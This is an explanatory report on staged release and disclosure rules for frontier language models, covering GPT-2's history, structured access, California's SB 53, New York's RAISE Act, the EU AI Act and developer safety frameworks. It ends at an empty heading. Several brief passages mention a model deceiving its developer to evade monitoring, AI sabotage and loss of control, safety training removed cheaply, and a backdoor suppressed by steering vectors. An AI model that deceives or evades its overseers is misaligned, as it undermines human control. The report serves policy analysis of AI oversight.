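# Testing and Staged Release of Large Language Models Before Public Access

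## What does it mean to develop a model in stages before the public can use it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and, in recent versions, operate other software. Its developer, the company or laboratory that trains it, decides who may use it and when. Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups of users, with checks between the steps. A group of related policy proposals would make staged release the rule for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of their time. Developers would build and test such a model internally, then let a few outsiders use it, and open it to everyone only once it met agreed safety conditions.

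"Release" is easy to confuse with "deployment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses "deployment" to mean putting a system to real use and "release" to mean giving other people access to the model, so a company can deploy a model internally before releasing it. Legal language is looser. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release.

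### From training to download

Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second phase, post-training, developers alternate between refining the model's behaviour with chosen examples and feedback and testing it, until they are satisfied with the results. Some testing happens long before outsiders are involved.

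Release stages vary. Seven of the developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) disclose theirs. Google, for instance, describes testing internally, then with trusted outside testers, then with a small share of its users, sometimes adding countries and languages in phases. A full path has seven steps, and many frontier models never reach the last one.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What it can take back |
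|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training team | Everything it chooses to record | Everything: it can retrain or delete the model |
| Internal use | Employees and the developer's own software | Everything it chooses to record | Access and permissions, though not work the model has already done |
| Outside testing | Selected assessors | Their queries, if they work through the developer's servers | Their access |
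| Limited preview | Selected partners | Activity on each known account | Any account, any capability, or the whole model |
| Paid access through the developer's servers | Customers, and people using the customers' products | Customers' traffic, but little about the people behind it | The same, at some cost to products built on the model |
| General release | Any customer or member of the public | Traffic in bulk, far too much for staff to read | The same, after many more people have had the chance to misuse it |
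| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing |

Developers have the most control over a model during internal use, when they use it for their own work, but this stage often has the fewest safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring, and security against theft. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. These systems may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Regulators and the public know only what the company chooses to tell them about its internal use.

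Outside testers usually see much less than employees do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls its lowest access level "black-box" access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs, with limited background information and very little time. That is enough only for basic assurance. So "outside experts tested the model" can describe anything from a quick look to a serious examination.

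The next stage is a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, dated 26 June 2026, announced that the company was opening its new flagship model to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part, and it said that testing would continue during the preview. Partners used the model through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI's forum post *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* gave 9 July as the date of general release, 13 days later. Paid access and general release were a single step for this model because OpenAI planned to widen access through the API and its chatbot, ChatGPT, at the same time.

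All the steps from preview to general release depend on the model staying on the developer's machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an account, update safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. But companies that sell models to other businesses, including IBM and Writer, reported to the transparency index that they lack information about how their customers' users employ the models. A host also cannot recall outputs it has already served, and a rival can train a "student" model on them, a technique called distillation, to copy some of the original model's ability without access to its weights.

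A developer loses control of each copy of a model that the public downloads. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. The developer also cannot repair copies on other people's machines, and users can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Running and altering the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, however, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier this kind of misuse is a danger mainly from well-resourced actors.

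Openness also has benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer never would have. People get these benefits later, or not at all, if the developer delays or refuses the last step.

### Which dangers can a stage address?

People who favour staged release have at least three different dangers in mind, and the stages do not work equally well against them.

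Misuse is harm that a person intends and the model assists. For example, someone might use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software, or to get expert-level laboratory instructions for a biological weapon. The case for staged release is most direct for misuse, because early on fewer people have access, the developer knows who they are, and it can shut out anyone who abuses the model.

A model can cause harm without anyone intending it, by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad advice. If it works as an agent, carrying out a task with little supervision, it may do damage before a person can step in. Releasing a model to a small group first limits how many people such failures can hurt, but it also limits how many failures are found, because a few dozen partners will not use a model in all the ways that millions will. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*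 (2021), by a large group of researchers mostly at Stanford, raises this problem and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly to widen the range of uses and partly so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies this as a malfunction, but staged release needs to treat it separately because the risk depends little on the number of outside users. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than proprietary release does. If that is right, withholding a model from the public also does little to prevent loss of control, and any protection from a staged policy has to come from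 tests and limits that apply before internal use begins.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

The term "staged release" dates from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes and feared that the larger ones would be better at tasks such as writing convincing fake news, so it released the smallest first. The 124-million-parameter version came out in February and the 355-million version in May, together with a collection of outputs from all four sizes so that others could practise detecting machine-written text. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

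The nine months were for research on risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with outside partners, and in August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model. Researchers at one partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A team at another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

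OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. Its researchers saw people discussing misuse but found no direct misuse in public forums. They could say least about the top tier, state-backed groups, whose activity is hard to observe.

The absence of visible misuse tells us little about whether the delay worked, because it could equally mean that the model was not much use to criminals. OpenAI leaned toward that explanation when it wrote that misuse would become more likely once synthetic text was more reliable and coherent. Other people were also catching up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance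 of OpenAI's policy. By November other groups had released larger language models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

The main benefit of the staged release may have been practice in handling high-stakes research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling such research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual process but doubted that it had warranted so much fanfare. His institute had adopted a staged release for its own language model, Grover.

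### From withholding files to controlling access

OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could not take a stage back once people had copied it. This was a strange choice for a cautious process, and OpenAI did not repeat it with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and required outside programmers to get approval before building products on it.

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the file, which they could copy and inspect. Doing this safely requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those rules. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access, because OpenAI varied only the size of the file, and a smaller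 model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

Shevlane's best example of the limits of withholding information is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for anything. Withholding information cannot block only certain uses, whereas the operator of a hosted service can allow some uses, forbid others, and change the rules later.

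The obvious objection is that this gives a lot of power to the companies that own the servers. Shevlane accepts that developers may choose badly, particularly when they have something to sell, and argues that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He also doubts that free downloads spread power in the sense that matters, because users can do as they like with a model but have no say in how anyone else uses it. This is a fair reply to the claim that openness is inherently democratic, but a weaker one to people who distrust the company and see no government stepping in.

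*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open release makes auditing and research easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman, who had been the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, found that after GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited their language models, especially powerful ones from large companies. She did not attribute this to caution alone, because large companies were also the ones able to build such models and keep them closed.

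According to Solaiman's history, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting it, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A staged release therefore works only while the developer can keep the weights secure. The same concern applies to a compromise in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would let only credentialed researchers download models that exceed safety thresholds. Solaiman considers restricted downloads a real but unreliable barrier, because researchers share files within their circles.

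According to a forum post titled *Staged release*, the phrase once meant publishing weaker weights first, but can now mean starting with fewer users, fewer features or a weaker version. The author doubted that stages add much when a model is only slightly better than those already available, or when a developer already tests thoroughly and monitors use well. The author thought no laboratory was yet doing all of that very well.

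### From a pause to a policy

None of this required developers to meet a common standard before releasing a model to the public. The demand for one reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts were to audit the protocols rigorously. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

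The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause in training models, not in releasing them. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay there. A year later, it complained that the creation and deployment of the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned, and it repeated the call for shared protocols and independent audits.

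The staged policy keeps those protocols and audits but drops the halt in training. It has three parts. Developers disclose what they are building, what it can do and what has gone wrong. They commit to agreed safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. And they widen access in steps, using pre-release tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards to decide when to admit the next group.

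Supporters of staged release argue that it adds safety because testers get time to find faults and defenders get time to prepare while the developer can still withdraw access. They also argue that the developer need not lose its competitive position, because it can continue training and use the model for its own research while withholding it from the public. This second argument makes it easier to win support for staged release than for a pause, but it complicates the safety argument, because the developer preserves its lead through internal use, where safeguards are often weakest and outsiders see least.

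## What must developers disclose, and what does disclosure achieve?

Outsiders see little of what happens inside a developer, and the mildest remedy is to require the developer to tell them. Legislators have also been more willing to write disclosure into law than any other part of a staged policy. California and the European Union now require it, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

California turned to transparency after a more ambitious bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then convened a group of experts to suggest a replacement. Their June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", using transparency to ensure safety.

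Starting with disclosure adds little burden. According to the legislature's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty mostly brings other developers up to the same standard. Legislators will also struggle to write good rules without knowing how often or how badly models go wrong, and incident reports can provide that information. Finally, disclosure lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. In California, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now risks a fine, where previously it risked embarrassment.

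### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. People disagree about whether training compute is a good way to identify dangerous models.

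A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

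These disclosures concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. The developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

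A developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model. A company below the revenue threshold can meet this requirement with little more than a product page listing the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

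Under SB 53, deploying a model triggers a report. "Deploy" means letting an outside party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Outside testing therefore does not trigger a report. A limited preview in which partners use the model in their work probably does, which would let the public read the risk summary before general release. On the timetable that OpenAI followed for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would have had 13 days to do so. A developer might avoid this early disclosure by presenting its preview as mainly an evaluation.

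Developers must also tell the state when something goes badly wrong. The act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

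The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

Under that list, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been harmed, even though the developer can never get the stolen copy back. The public will learn fairly little from the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary, but it will be anonymised, so readers will not know whose model was involved.

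The state also gets information from employees. A developer may not punish staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee need only show that the warning contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the warning. Other staff, such as an engineer who happens to discover a danger, must rely on California's older whistleblower law. The new protections do not cover talking to journalists.

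Only the attorney general can enforce the publication and reporting duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own safety framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model faces no fine for ignoring its duties under the act.

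### New York's stricter copy

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that prohibition, and she signed the bill in December. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's law.

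The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's main definitions almost word for word but is stricter in several places. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. A large developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules, including new reporting duties. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that California gave its agency no such broad power. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, though that is a tenth of what legislators first passed.

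Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the new office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not the model's safety, so the requirement resembles licensing only a little. Unlike California's law, New York's act has no whistleblower section.

A federal challenge could overturn either law. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees both laws as prime targets.

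### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act lets authorities see much more than the public can. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets the duties of every company that offers a general-purpose model. The company must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results ready for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The only document it must publish is a summary of the content it used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

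*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter gives them a way to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has also published a template for incident reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is sensible, because a company that fears incriminating itself will delay reporting for as long as it thinks the wording allows.

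The larger difference from the American state laws is that the European Commission can act on what it learns. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reports that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request.

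| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summary of training content |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
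| Can an authority hold back an unsafe model? | No | No | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | By the attorney general | From January 2027 | By the Commission, since August 2026 |

The difference between the fines is larger than it appears in the table. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European maximum as the higher of the two amounts, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Even a few dozen violations in California would cost that company far less.

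It is unclear how often the Commission will use these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, Commission officials call technical dialogue with developers their "first tool of choice" and say this did not change in August. The EU AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

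### What developers disclose in practice

These laws are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence of what developers disclose comes from a voluntary exercise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third edition of a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, who scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. One release indicator is whether the developer discloses its release stages, which Google and some others do. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched for public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

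The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

I would be wrong to read all of that as growing secrecy.

The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

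The five large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, public shaming can get companies to disclose enough to avoid a low score, but not much more.

Companies usually publish evaluations of a model's abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. None of them adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. A high score for disclosure does not guarantee safety, because a company can earn points by accurately describing weak safeguards.

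Legal duties have not always led developers to disclose. The EU's duty to publish a summary of a model's training content began to apply in August 2025, a few days after the Commission's AI Office issued a template for it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from the major developers, although many of them had published updated models since the duty began. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The search therefore shows how companies treated the duty before fines were possible, and they may behave differently now that the Commission can impose them.

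### A small copy for outside researchers

Outsiders who cannot repeat a developer's tests might learn more from a model they can examine themselves. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small version of it as well. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters. The developer would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then refine it by distillation from the large model. After a security check, the developer would publish the weights under a permissive open-source licence, one to three months after deploying the original. If a company failed to comply, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases.

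Researchers at the company Martian, who wrote the proposal, put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter miniature at $92,759, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Their range for miniatures of a trillion-parameter model is 5 billion to 50 billion parameters, so this one is near the low end and larger ones would cost more.

Studying a small model in place of a larger one is useful only if the findings carry over. The main evidence that they do comes from an experiment with a back door, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Researchers found a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, that suppressed the back door in a model with half a billion parameters. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%.

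This is encouraging, but the larger models were only three and six times the size of the small one, whereas under the proposal the original would be 20 to 200 times the size of its miniature. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models, and that research on this kind of transfer is young. They cite distillation results with under 2% loss of ability as evidence that miniatures are faithful, yet also argue that miniatures will be too weak to compete with the original or to be of much use to criminals. A copy that lost so little ability would be a commercial rival and a security problem, and nobody could recall it after release.

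Miniature versions of a model could still help researchers develop better safety methods, and the cost is small. They would be of little help in deciding whether to release the original model, because they would come out after that decision and could not reveal a dangerous ability that only the original had.

### Knowing about a danger and stopping it

If a large developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, SB 53 requires the developer to summarise that result by the time it deploys the model. It may deploy the model without an official approving the report first. Defenders of the law can answer that the developer's own safety framework will often forbid such a release, and that the state can fine a company for breaking its framework. But the developer wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

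The developer also assesses its own models. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of outside assessors but sets no minimum for what they must do. The law bans false statements, but a company can run a weak test and describe it honestly without violating that ban.

More detail would help outsiders check these reports, but some details would also help attackers. An exact account of how testers got past a filter would let others repeat it, and a description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Readers still can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the developer. The EU addresses this by letting officials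 see the documentation in confidence, which works only if there are enough officials to read it.

Anthropic had long supported transparency rules, including New York's, but in June 2026 it said they were no longer enough. The argument for that view is that disclosing a risk protects people if someone has time to respond. Customers can leave, legislators can write a rule, and a prosecutor can sue. If one release could give many people the means to carry out a mass-casualty attack, these responses may all come too late. Someone would have to be able to stop the release beforehand, and under the California and New York laws only the developer can do that.

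## What do safety frameworks commit developers to?

California and New York leave it to developers to stop a dangerous release, so a lot depends on the rules developers have written for themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, weakening some commitments.

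### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names an ability that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a level of that ability as the "capability threshold", and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before going further, and must stop if it can't. Someone in the company has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

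*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for more precise commitments, modeled on those in aviation and nuclear power. It recommends that a developer first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign of control. For example, if a model can guide a novice through most of the steps to a weapon, its filters must stop nearly every attempt by skilled testers to extract those steps. The thresholds also need a safety margin, because models can gain abilities unexpectedly.

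Companies are vaguer in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets its lowest weapons threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones. These include filters, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. The policy gives no figure for how much help is significant or how often the filters may fail.

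Anthropic says nobody can yet specify which tests will settle these questions for future models, so it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument.

### Three companies compared

The table uses Anthropic's version of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
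|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and a more tentative treatment of AI that resists control |
| What follows a crossing | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A review of the case for safety before release and, for research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
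| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who else has a say | The board and an independent trust, whose approval is necessary only in some cases | The board, which can reverse a decision | No named person with a veto |
| If a rival goes ahead | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | May lower its safeguards after confirming and announcing that the risk has changed | Presents its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry |

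The companies disagree on which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI has given a model its highest rating for that ability. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and dropped it in 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

All three companies worry about automated research because a model that speeds up AI development could bring every other danger closer. Anthropic's threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and automation could plausibly account for much of it. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and get 3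 times as much out of each unit of it, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Making researchers twice as productive would not meet this test, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic also clarified in July 2026 that it would not count a case where AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

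### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report assessing its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, make the final judgement on each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board must approve any change to the policy but does not normally have to approve decisions made under it.

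The one exception is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and wants to proceed largely because rivals would create that risk anyway. This adds a check on the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

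OpenAI's board has the broader power to reverse decisions by the company's leadership, but directors can use it only if they learn of a problem in time. Stelling and colleagues found that, across the industry, it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

### If a rival goes ahead

Anthropic's first policy applied regardless of what anyone else did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

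Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in its February 2026 rewrite. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.

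Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a commitment to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with a model past the threshold can already make such a case, and Anthropic must match them.

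The most likely situation falls between these two. Several companies are close together, and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not promise to.

Anthropic also admits that the dilemma behind the change "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise until it did. But a promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and outsiders are better off knowing in advance. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, though it also implies that the company could not keep its original commitment under competition.

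All three companies now make some allowance for what rivals do. OpenAI's clause, added in 2025, requires that any lower safeguards not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. Each company that relaxes a safeguard because a rival has done so gives other companies another precedent for doing the same.

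### What else has changed

Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses at length how the company's own systems might sabotage its work and how the company monitors them. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews, and it must approve the reviewers. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

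Other revisions have removed fixed criteria that outsiders could check. Google DeepMind originally aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of fine-tuning progress. In later versions of its framework, it promises regular testing instead. OpenAI originally rated each model's risk after safeguards and barred general release of any model rated above "Medium". It now rates the model's abilities and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is a more sensible way to assess risk, but it replaces a simple rule with the company's judgement.

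It is also unclear how far California could enforce any of this. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a developer violating its own framework. Anthropic handles the state's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

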